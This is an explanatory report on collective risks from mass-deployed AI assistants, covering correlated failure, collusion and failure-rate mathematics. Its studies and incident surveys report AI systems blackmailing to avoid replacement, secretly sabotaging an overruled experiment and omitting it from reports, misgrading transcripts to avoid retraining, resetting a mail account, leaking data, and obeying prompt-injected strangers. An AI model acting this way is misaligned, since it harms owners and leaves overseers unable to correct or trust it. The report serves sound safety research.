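# Could AI systems widely deployed as servants pose a collective risk to humanity?

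## What would make AI servants a collective risk?

An AI assistant is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person or a firm. It can answer questions, read its owner's mail, order groceries, fill in a tax form, or write and run software. Developers call an assistant an agent when it acts over many steps using tools such as a web browser. During 2026, several of the largest technology companies began to offer agents to ordinary customers. These agents work around the clock, and customers give them access to email, calendars and shopping accounts.

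Most research on AI safety concerns a single system, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The usual worry is that one assistant will do something its owner did not want. A collective risk comes from millions of assistants working at the same time, many of them running the same program. Whether it could endanger humanity as a whole, rather than only some customers, depends a good deal on how companies build and run these systems.

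### From one model to millions of assistants

Every assistant runs on a model, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. The provider, the company that trains the model or runs the service, loads the same numbers onto many machines. Each running instance is called a copy and has its own task and memory. Training, which sets the numbers, takes a great deal of computing power and money, but duplicating the result costs almost nothing. A developer can therefore spread the expense over many copies, and Hammond and colleagues put the number in the millions.

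Two copies of the same model that receive the same text will respond in much the same way, apart from some randomness that providers usually leave in. One person's assistant differs from a neighbor's because each copy receives different instructions and memories. The provider writes standing rules, an employer may add some, and the owner says what she wants done. When an owner mentions a nut allergy, the surrounding software typically saves a note and includes it in the text the model receives next time, without changing the numbers in the model.

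A model by itself only produces text. In an agent, the model also has tools, and some of its text is a command to use them, such as to open a web page or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. This repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it.

OpenAI's Dots, introduced on September 29, 2026, have all of these parts. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, each Dot ran at launch on a model named GPT-6 Astra. It worked inside its own virtual machine (a walled-off computer that exists as software on a bigger one), with a browser and connections to more than 4,000 apps. A Dot signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never receives. It keeps its memory across channels, so an owner can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack, a workplace messaging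 service. When it has no assigned task, it does background research, during which it can read but cannot send messages or change anything. It can also pass work to sub-agents, as Shivam (2026) reported in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, so one owner with one Dot may have several copies at work.

An assistant can also outlast the model it started with and still be the same assistant to its owner. By November, Dots could run on a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026).

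The provider has more control over Dots than their owners do. An owner can set rules, require her Dot to ask before certain actions, and stop a task. But Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that she cannot delete a particular memory without deleting the whole Dot. The provider can change the model and the standing rules for everybody at once. When OpenAI widened access to Dots on December 2, it announced that a Dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", though it would still check before important actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Many owners will have welcomed this, but one company changed how readily a whole population of assistants acts unprompted.

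With OpenClaw, the owner sets up the assistant instead of a large company. OpenClaw is free, open-source software that the programmer Peter Steinberger began building in November 2025. It links a model to the files on the owner's computer and to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The agent still needs a model, and Malay Mail gives OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples. An owner who avoids the big companies' assistants may therefore still be using the same model as millions of those companies' customers.

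### What assistants do, and for how many people

Much of the work these agents do is routine. A Dot can watch property listings for a house hunter, or find out why a household bill has gone up and look for something cheaper (Gulf News, *From finding deals to tracking bills*). It can fill dinner carts on several delivery services, with estimated taxes and tip, and let the owner choose (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*). Muse, Meta's rival agent, fills out forms, books travel and tracks expenses. Some of the work for businesses is more sensitive. OpenAI has announced specialist Dots for access management, which means controlling who in a company can get into which systems. The Indian Express notes that a company can give each one its own identity and credentials.

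People still control some of what AI assistants do. A Dot can make purchases through a service that OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, but the owner confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That check covers only payments, not everything else an assistant might do with an owner's accounts.

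The largest user figures are for chatbots, and they don't show how many people let the software act for them. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), and in December it put the number of paying users at more than 100 million. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by October, up from 650 million a year earlier. That number excludes AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, which also has a billion monthly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* (2026). Many people use more than one of these products, so adding the figures together would count some people more than once.

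Agents have far fewer users. Meta launched Muse on September 8, only in the United States and Canada. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that, according to Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people had started using it by late October. About a quarter of them used it every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, which would be about 2.5 million people. Shopping was the most common use. The OpenClaw project claimed more than three million users in April 2026. By August, about 388,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub, the site where programmers share software, according to Mint's *OpenClaw creator turns to X after app review delay* (2026). Dots were at first for customers on expensive plans and some business plans, and since December 2 they have also come with the $20-a-month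 subscription.

The published figures for Muse and OpenClaw together come to roughly one agent user for every ninety weekly ChatGPT users. That ratio could change quickly, because companies are adding agents to products people already have: Muse to WhatsApp and Instagram, Gemini to Android phones, and Copilot to Microsoft Office. Meta says it is building the capacity to serve more than a billion people with Muse over the next few years. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun expects the bundling of agents with existing products to leave a few firms in control of the market.

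### When many accidents become one

Suppose that ten million assistants each make one wrong payment every thousand days, on average, and that the errors are independent. About ten thousand payments then go wrong every day, and the daily number almost always stays between 9,700 and 10,300. This is a nuisance, but banks can plan for it and insurers can price it. Adding another million assistants adds about a thousand more such errors a day. A risk is collective when the harm does not add up this predictably, which can happen in three ways.

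One thing that would make AI servants a collective risk is a shared cause of failure. For example, an update might make a popular assistant file insurance renewals as junk mail. A single owner who lost her policy this way could get it back with a phone call, but if it happened to two million owners in the same week, the insurers' phone lines would jam and many people would drive without insurance before anybody noticed the pattern. Engineers speak of correlated failure when breakdowns tend to happen together because they have a common source, which here might be a flaw in the model, a bad update or an attacker. This can happen even if the assistants don't communicate and have no aim beyond sorting the mail.

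Assistants could also collude, working together against the people they serve. A small firm might have one assistant keep its books and another check them. If the second lets the first's errors through, the owner is worse off than with no checker, because she has stopped looking for errors herself. Hammond and colleagues use the word "collusion" a little more broadly, for cooperation in any setting where people do not want it, and give markets as their example. Opportunities for collusion may grow. According to Inc. Russia, Zuckerberg has described a future network in which the Muses of friends and relatives solve problems together, and in which a shopper deals with a company's AI representative instead of searching its website. Such contacts would be useful, but they would also let assistants with different owners directly affect one another's behavior.

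The remaining route requires no malfunction or conspiracy. For example, thousands of people in a city might each ask for a good table on Saturday night, and each assistant might book four restaurants to be safe, then cancel three an hour before dinner. The diners would be happy, but the restaurants would have turned customers away all week only to end up half empty. An engineer who inspected any one assistant would find it doing what its owner asked. Hammond and colleagues point out more generally that aligning each agent with the person it works for does not prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge. Von Thun worries about a similar problem with higher stakes, in which agents' coordinated purchases or investments threaten financial stability. His article is an opinion piece and does not estimate the size of the danger.

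Correlated failure and collusion both become much more serious if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers and owners did not intend. This can happen because a model's aims come from training rather than from code its developers write. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, but the score only approximates what people want. If customers give good ratings to an assistant that reports a finished job, training on those ratings may produce one that reports finished jobs whether or not it has done them. Misalignment differs from a mistake, such as getting a date wrong, because the system competently pursues the wrong aim, and from misuse, where the bad aim is the owner's. Real cases include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Later that year, OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because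 of deceptive behavior (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026).

A tendency of this sort lies in the model's weights, so every copy has it, though it may not show in all of them because their instructions and tasks differ. This makes it hard to classify. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and they name alignment as an example. That is reasonable for a survey of how agents interact. But the risk from a misaligned model with ten million copies comes partly from the model itself and partly from the number of copies, so a researcher who considers only one of these could underestimate it.

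None of the everyday examples above would threaten humanity, because people would renew their insurance and restaurants would start charging deposits. To threaten humanity, a collective failure would have to do damage that people could not repair, for instance by disabling food, power and payment systems for so long that societies broke down, or lead to a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens and people can no longer stop them.

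By the middle of the twentieth century, fiction had covered both the rebellious servant and the obedient one. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", a factory supplies the world with artificial workers, who revolt and kill nearly everyone. The factory's director wants each country to make robots with their own color and language, so that they could never unite, but he gets no chance to try this.

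In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", machines called humanoids have orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They guard people so thoroughly that they forbid driving, cooking and anything else that carries a risk, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. A central machine on a distant planet directs every humanoid, and the man who built it tries to destroy it but fails.

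## Do AI assistants act against the people they serve?

Assistants sometimes harm their owners, who often cannot tell why. Shane Mac, who runs a startup in Nashville, had two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. One could read his bank accounts, and the other worked in his company's Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that an employee warned him in autumn 2026 that a message to the whole team showed his checking and savings balances.

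Mac's agent could have made a mistake, misreading an instruction while trying to carry it out. An outsider could have hijacked it, getting it to work for them. Or it could have chosen to act against its instructions, meaning that it had the instruction and a permitted way to do the job but did something else. ("Chosen" describes the behavior and implies nothing about an inner life.) The agent turned out to have confused two chat groups with similar names, which Mac attributed to an ambiguous instruction. Mistakes and hijacks can do a lot of damage, but only choosing to act against instructions suggests that the model is misaligned.

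Some complaints fit none of these descriptions, because the owner gave permission without realizing it. Matt Robb, a YouTuber, asked Meta's Muse to sell some things online and found that it had sent out his home address. He later worked out that he had clicked "allow always" instead of "allow one time", according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*. Annica Benning's agent, from the startup Instinct, bought a bikini that she says she never approved. It normally sends her a link to approve any credit card payment, but this purchase used store credit, which she thinks the check did not cover. Jason Aten, a columnist, is certain he never let Muse read his text messages, but a Meta executive replied that the feature works only if the user turns it on.

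Hijacks often work through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where the assistant will read it and the assistant obeys it as if its owner had written it. A stranger may be able to do this without hiding the text. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that attacks through OpenClaw's memory, instruction and skill files succeeded more than 60% of the time on average.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

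In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. They invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All six could run commands freely on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

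The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered to reset the whole email account, asked her twice to confirm, and went ahead. It then reported that the password was gone, although the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

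Another researcher pretended to need a lost message urgently. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails and later the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent named Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number included.

Very little of this looks like agents pursuing their own aims. The agents mostly did what insistent people told them to, and they had no reliable way to tell an owner from a stranger. They were also less independent than the researchers expected, usually coming back for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act on their own.

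The test was harsher than careful use would be, because OpenClaw's security advice tells owners to keep people they don't trust away from the agent. Owners may well ignore that advice, but Shapira and colleagues were trying to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025, tested whether a model would turn against the company it worked for, without any outsider involved, when its goal or its own future was at stake. The experiments covered 16 models, from other companies as well as Anthropic, according to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model had a role in a fictional company and access to the company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was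 having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *teaching claude why*.

In another scenario, an executive was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen. According to the summary in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), models often let him die by not reporting the emergency, though Anthropic itself called the situation highly improbable.

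Newer models do much better on these tests. Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, models from several companies refused to take the harmful action. But both scenarios are now famous, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less public ones.

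There is another reason not to make too much of a perfect score. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model was given tools and a plot, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%.

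Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those in its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can pass this test without being much safer in other situations.

### What newer models do in newer tests

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios and ran them 20 times on each model. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment because the experiment would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader has overruled the objection.

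Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of the 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. In one run it replaced a key file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to finish normally but changed nothing. It left this out of its report and admitted it only when the project leader asked pointed questions. This was probably deliberate, because the model had written beforehand that cancelling the job would alert the team and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". Its action matches that reasoning, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its actions.

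Of the eleven other models, only Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. The other ten never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stopped or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

A second experiment separated choice from error more clearly. Models graded transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, so the right label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, but in only 3% when told that the label "compliant" would be used to train out compliant behavior. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so misreading alone would not explain so large a difference. Models from other companies were much less affected. But all the refusals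 concerned AI welfare or mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand, so other subjects might have affected other models more.

Obedience is sometimes the worse outcome. In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asks his agent to help hide a payment he has made to himself. xAI's Grok 4.3 altered the company's records for him in 19 of 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In the research scenario, Grok had interfered with its employer's work in only three runs and Sonnet in eleven. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often altered the records too, but in one run it passed the founder's private information to a lawyer and warned his investors after he had told it to stop. Many people would sympathize with that, but OpenAI's published rules say an agent should refuse to help in such a case rather than inform on the user, since it may have misunderstood the evidence.

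### Do staged tests invite bad behavior?

Critics object that the designers of these experiments elicit the misbehavior by supplying a motive and an opportunity, then revising the story until something goes wrong. A model may also recognize the fiction and play the villain. Kutasov and colleagues' own explanation, that Claude took the blackmail prompt for a story, lends this some support. In 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

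An agent that blackmailed its owner's colleague because it mistook her inbox for fiction would still do harm. Agents also overstep outside tests designed to provoke misbehavior. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes such tests and lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from tests of ability, where agents cheated on their tasks, and most of the rest come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and did something to conceal it. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so routine checks could have caught them all.

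The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience in its own tests. It had switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of its prompts contained errors, which all supports the critics' objection. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 96%, or 11 runs in 20, as a forecast for ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the behavior occurs only in laboratory tests.

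### Nearly 700 reports from real use

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) contains the largest collection of cases from ordinary use. The three researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat, and found 3.39 million.

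A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. In a trial on 52 posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. It gave 895 posts a score of five or more. The researchers then merged reports of the same event, which left 698 incidents.

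Calling all 698 incidents scheming would be an overstatement. The count includes behavior that was only covert or only misaligned, and 516 of the incidents scored five, the lowest qualifying score. A five means that the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or the report was somewhat doubtful.

No incident scored a nine, and only one scored an eight. In that one, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

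Other incidents were closer to everyday disloyalty. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of its owner's emails while the owner repeatedly told it to stop. Another, running on a Kimi model, failed to start Claude Opus when its user asked it to and posed as Opus for seven hours. The most damaging incidents were often the hardest to classify. Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a system, causing a 13-hour outage, but bad judgment could explain this just as well as a hidden aim.

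Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in online discussion doesn't explain the whole rise. But OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months, and more people using agents would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this. The data therefore cannot support Common Dreams' report that chatbots were scheming nearly five times as often.

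The sample is skewed in other ways too. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and they post what surprises them. Some screenshots may be fake. But many owners never notice a deception, or can't publish the evidence because it belongs to their employer. The researchers think the true number is almost certainly higher.

### How often does it happen?

Nobody knows how often an assistant in ordinary use chooses to act against its owner. Estimating the rate requires a count of incidents and a count of the occasions on which one could have occurred. The posts on X provide only a count of incidents. The staged tests provide both counts, but only for situations that researchers designed to produce failures. The tests are also small. Misbehavior in 11 of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74% in that one scenario, and a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs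 could still have a true rate of one in ten.

The closest available estimate of how often this happens in real work comes from OpenAI. It monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and recorded about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity, according to IT Brief UK. That is at most about one run in ten thousand, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but the runs all involved coding agents inside one company, the alerts cover only behavior the monitor could detect, and the period ended before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

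The rate at which assistants act against their owners is unknown, and it matters a great deal across a large population. Suppose ten million assistants each carry out ten tasks a day. If they act against their owners in one task in ten thousand, there are 10,000 incidents a day, and an average owner has roughly a 30% chance of at least one in a year. If the rate is one in ten million, there are ten incidents a day, and most owners will never experience one. The evidence from ordinary use does not rule out either rate. Even a reliable average would not show how serious the incidents were, or whether they happened separately or all at once.

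The companies that run AI assistants could better estimate how often the assistants scheme, since they hold most of the logs needed. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching the logs of real agent runs, examining the worst examples by hand, and counting scheming as a share of all runs.

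## Are many systems more dangerous than one?

A failure rate too low to worry about in one assistant can matter a great deal when ten million are deployed. But having many agents can also make a system more robust, which Hammond and colleagues list as a possible benefit, while they list correlated failure as a risk.

People who argue about this often mix up three comparisons. The first is between a single assistant and many copies of it. The second is between ten million copies of one model and ten million systems running several different models. The third is between a model in public use and the same model kept inside the company that built it. A company that keeps a model private may still run a great many copies for its own work. Keeping it private mainly changes what the copies can reach and who is watching them. So even if ten million copies are worse than one, that alone is not enough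 reason to keep a model from the public.

### Ten million independent assistants

Suppose that an assistant has a probability p of failing badly in a given year, for instance by emptying its owner's bank account. It gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, meaning that one assistant's failure makes no other's more or less likely, the chance that all N assistants get through is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one fails is what remains:

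P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten million assistants each have an independent 1-in-10-million chance per year of emptying their owner's account. An owner could reasonably ignore such a small risk, but the provider faces about a 63% chance each year that at least one account will be emptied.

The answer is below 100%, even though the average number of failures is exactly one a year (N × p), because years with two or three failures balance the years with none. The average is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. About 37% of such days would pass without a harmful output. This hardly affects the paper's argument, since with five million queries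 a day the chance of at least one would be above 99%.

Many failures in the same year are far less likely than one or two. In the example with the bank accounts, no assistant fails in about 37% of years, exactly one fails in another 37%, and two fail in 18%. The chance of ten or more in the same year is about 1 in 9 million. The chance of a thousand or more, written as a decimal, starts with over 2,500 zeros after the decimal point.

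Spreading work over many independent assistants can therefore be safer than giving it all to one. A single assistant with access to all ten million accounts, and the same 1-in-10-million chance of failing in a year, would also empty one account a year on average, but it would do so by emptying all of them at once, on average once in ten million years. With separate assistants, the losses are small and spread out over time, so banks can refund them.

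This is no comfort if one failure is enough to cause the harm. If a single copy gives a terrorist working instructions for making a pathogen, it hardly matters that the other copies refused. The right measure is then the chance of at least one failure, which rises with every request. Angell and colleagues tested this by putting 313 harmful requests to five small, freely available models. One request was for an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer. With the usual randomness switched on and 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The models behind commercial assistants are much larger, so these percentages probably don't apply to them, but the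 results show that a model that refuses a request once may still answer it harmfully on another try.

Assistants also differ in how likely they are to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this by giving each query its own probability of a bad output, then multiplying the chances that each one goes well to get the chance that they all do. When the probabilities of a bad output are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. A thousand assistants doing risky work, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure, would add 0.1 to that sum, as would a million meal planners, each with a 1-in-10-million chance.

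### When failures share a cause

Copies of the same model are not independent, and even slight dependence can change the chance that they all fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm follows only if all ten fail. Harm then occurs 1 time in 10 billion if the safeguards are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, which is no better than having one safeguard.

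Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming of the company General Atomic proposed in the mid-1970s for the backup equipment in nuclear plants. Three identical pumps can each wear out separately, but a flood or an error in the maintenance manual can stop all three. The model splits each unit's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A share β (the Greek letter beta) comes from causes that hit every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit one unit at a time:

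probability of a common-cause failure = β × p

probability of an independent failure = (1 − β) × p

If β is 10% for Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, the common cause alone makes them all fail together 1% of the time. That is a hundred million times the rate for fully independent safeguards, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures are still independent.

Under the same split, each of the ten million assistants has a 9-in-100-million chance of failing by itself in a year, and the whole population has a 1-in-100-million chance of failing together. The independent failures average 0.9 a year. The common cause adds an average of 0.1, because it is extremely rare but makes all ten million assistants fail at once. The total still averages one failure a year. The chance of at least one failure drops slightly, from 63% to 59%, because some of the failures now happen together. A regulator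 who looked only at the average number of failures would see no difference between the two populations.

The difference appears when harm grows faster than the number of failures. Two emptied bank accounts are about twice as bad as one. Ten million emptied in a day would probably be much more than ten million times as bad, because the banks could not refund everybody and people with untouched accounts would rush to withdraw their money. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number failing. The common cause then contributes its probability multiplied by the square of ten million:

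1/100,000,000 × 10,000,000² = 1,000,000

The independent failures contribute only about 1.7 to the expected harm, which is the average of the square of their number (0.9 + 0.9²). Nearly all the expected harm comes from an event that would almost certainly not happen in anyone's lifetime.

Harm may not grow with the square of the number of failures. If it is proportional to the number of failures, the common cause contributes 0.1 and independent failures contribute 0.9, and correlation doesn't change the average harm. But the common cause can dominate even if harm grows much more slowly than the square. If harm grows with the number of failures to the power of 1.5, the common cause contributes about 316 and independent failures about 1.2.

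The figure of a million also depends on every assistant failing together. A bad update may affect only assistants doing a particular kind of task, and a provider can test updates on a few customers first. If each shared failure hit 1% of the assistants but happened a hundred times as often, the figure would fall to 10,000, which is still far above 1.7.

A more basic problem with using a β of 10% is that nobody has measured β for AI assistants. Ten percent may be reasonable for pumps, which wear out separately. Software does not wear out, and copies of one model share its flaws, so it probably makes more sense to estimate the shared cause directly. If a provider has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of releasing an update that makes all ten million assistants fail, such updates add an average of 10,000 failures a year. Practically every expected failure then has a common cause, so β is close to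 100%.

### Would several models be safer?

One way to limit a shared failure is to have assistants run different models. Suppose that each model has a 1% chance of a fatal defect, one that will eventually make every copy of it fail. The ten million assistants could all run one model, or five companies could each supply a fifth of them with a model of their own. If the defects are independent, the chance of a catastrophe depends on how many assistants have to fail to cause one:

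| Share of assistants that must fail | Chance with one model | Chance with five models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 1% | 4.9% |
| More than 20%, up to 40% | 1% | About 0.1% |
| More than 40%, up to 60% | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 60%, up to 80% | 1% | About 1 in 20 million |
| More than 80% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |

The 4.9% is the chance that at least one of the five models has a defect (1 − 0.99^5). For more than 40% of the assistants to fail, at least three models must be defective. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five, and the chance that all three in a given set are defective is about one in a million, so the chance of a failure this large is roughly 1 in 100,000.

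Five models are therefore about five times as dangerous as one if a single bad model can cause a catastrophe, and about a thousand times safer if it takes a majority of all assistants. On average, 1% of assistants fail whether there is one model or five. If harm grows with the square of the share that fails, five models reduce the expected harm to about a fifth. People who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree about variety because they have different catastrophes in mind. Someone who worries about a model designing a weapon should want as few models as possible, each very carefully tested, while someone who worries about a nationwide breakdown of payments should want several.

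*A simulation of the insurance industry* (2021) found a similar pattern in a simulated market where insurance firms used computer models to judge the risk of catastrophes. Changing the number of models in use hardly affected the total number of bankruptcy events, but it greatly affected the number of very large ones, in which a big share of the firms failed together. Relying on too few models made the industry more fragile. The firms were simple programs, so the result supports the general reasoning about shared errors but does not give a figure for AI.

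The advantage in the table shrinks quickly if the companies have unequal market shares. Suppose one model runs 60% of all assistants and four others run 10% each. A defect in the largest model is enough to make a majority of assistants fail, while defects in all four smaller ones are not. The chance of a majority failure is therefore 1%, the same as with a single model. The number of models on the market is a poor guide to this risk unless we also know how many people use each.

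The protection from having several models also shrinks if they share defects, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same text or copied one another's methods. If five models each have a 1% risk of failing, and a tenth of that risk comes from a cause common to all five, the chance that at least three fail is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 if they fail independently. The similarity of the leading models therefore matters more than their number.

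Variety might also lower the quality of each model, because five companies in a hurry may test their models less well than one company with more time and money. Suppose this raises each model's chance of a fatal defect from 1% to 5%. The chance that at least one of the five is defective is then nearly 23%, which would be terrible if one defective model were enough to cause a catastrophe. But the chance that a majority are defective is only about 0.12%, well below the 1% for a single model. So five models could be safer than one even if each is tested much less well, provided that a catastrophe requires a majority to be defective and that the defects arise independently.

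### Do small failures give warning of large ones?

People find out about rare problems sooner with a large population of assistants than with a small one, which is a clear advantage. Doctors have a simple rule for judging how much they can learn from a record without failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered it as a reminder to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. If something has not gone wrong in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications still cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%.

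The rule comes from the same formula as the chance of at least one failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to about 5% when n × p is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one failure.

Ten million assistants that each do ten tasks a day complete 100 million tasks daily. A day without failures would put the failure rate below about 3 in 100 million tasks. A single assistant would need more than 27,000 years to complete as many tasks. If the first failures are small, such as a wrong payment or a deleted folder, the provider can find and correct the flaw before anything worse happens.

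But this limit holds only if someone notices every failure. If the provider's checks catch only one in ten, the limit rises tenfold, to 30 in 100 million. Owners will report an emptied bank account, but they may never learn that an assistant passed on their data.

OpenAI has applied this kind of reasoning to real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehavior. The rule of three would suggest an upper limit of about 1 in 233,000 conversations on the rate of any unseen type. Their limit was looser, about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed the audit would reliably find a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. A type of misbehavior just below that limit would still occur more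 than 28,000 times in a billion conversations. The sample also left out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so the result applies more to chatbots than to assistants that act for people.

The same work describes a small failure that scale makes visible. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking. They later concluded that they could have found it before release by having the new model write the next reply in old conversations and auditing the results. Predicting how often it would happen was harder. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

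Very rare failures are a bigger problem for this method. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10%. Public use would reveal the failure much sooner, but only after it had caused a catastrophe.

Developers can look for rare failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues first estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if it has not done so yet. They then use the pattern among the ten most dangerous queries to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

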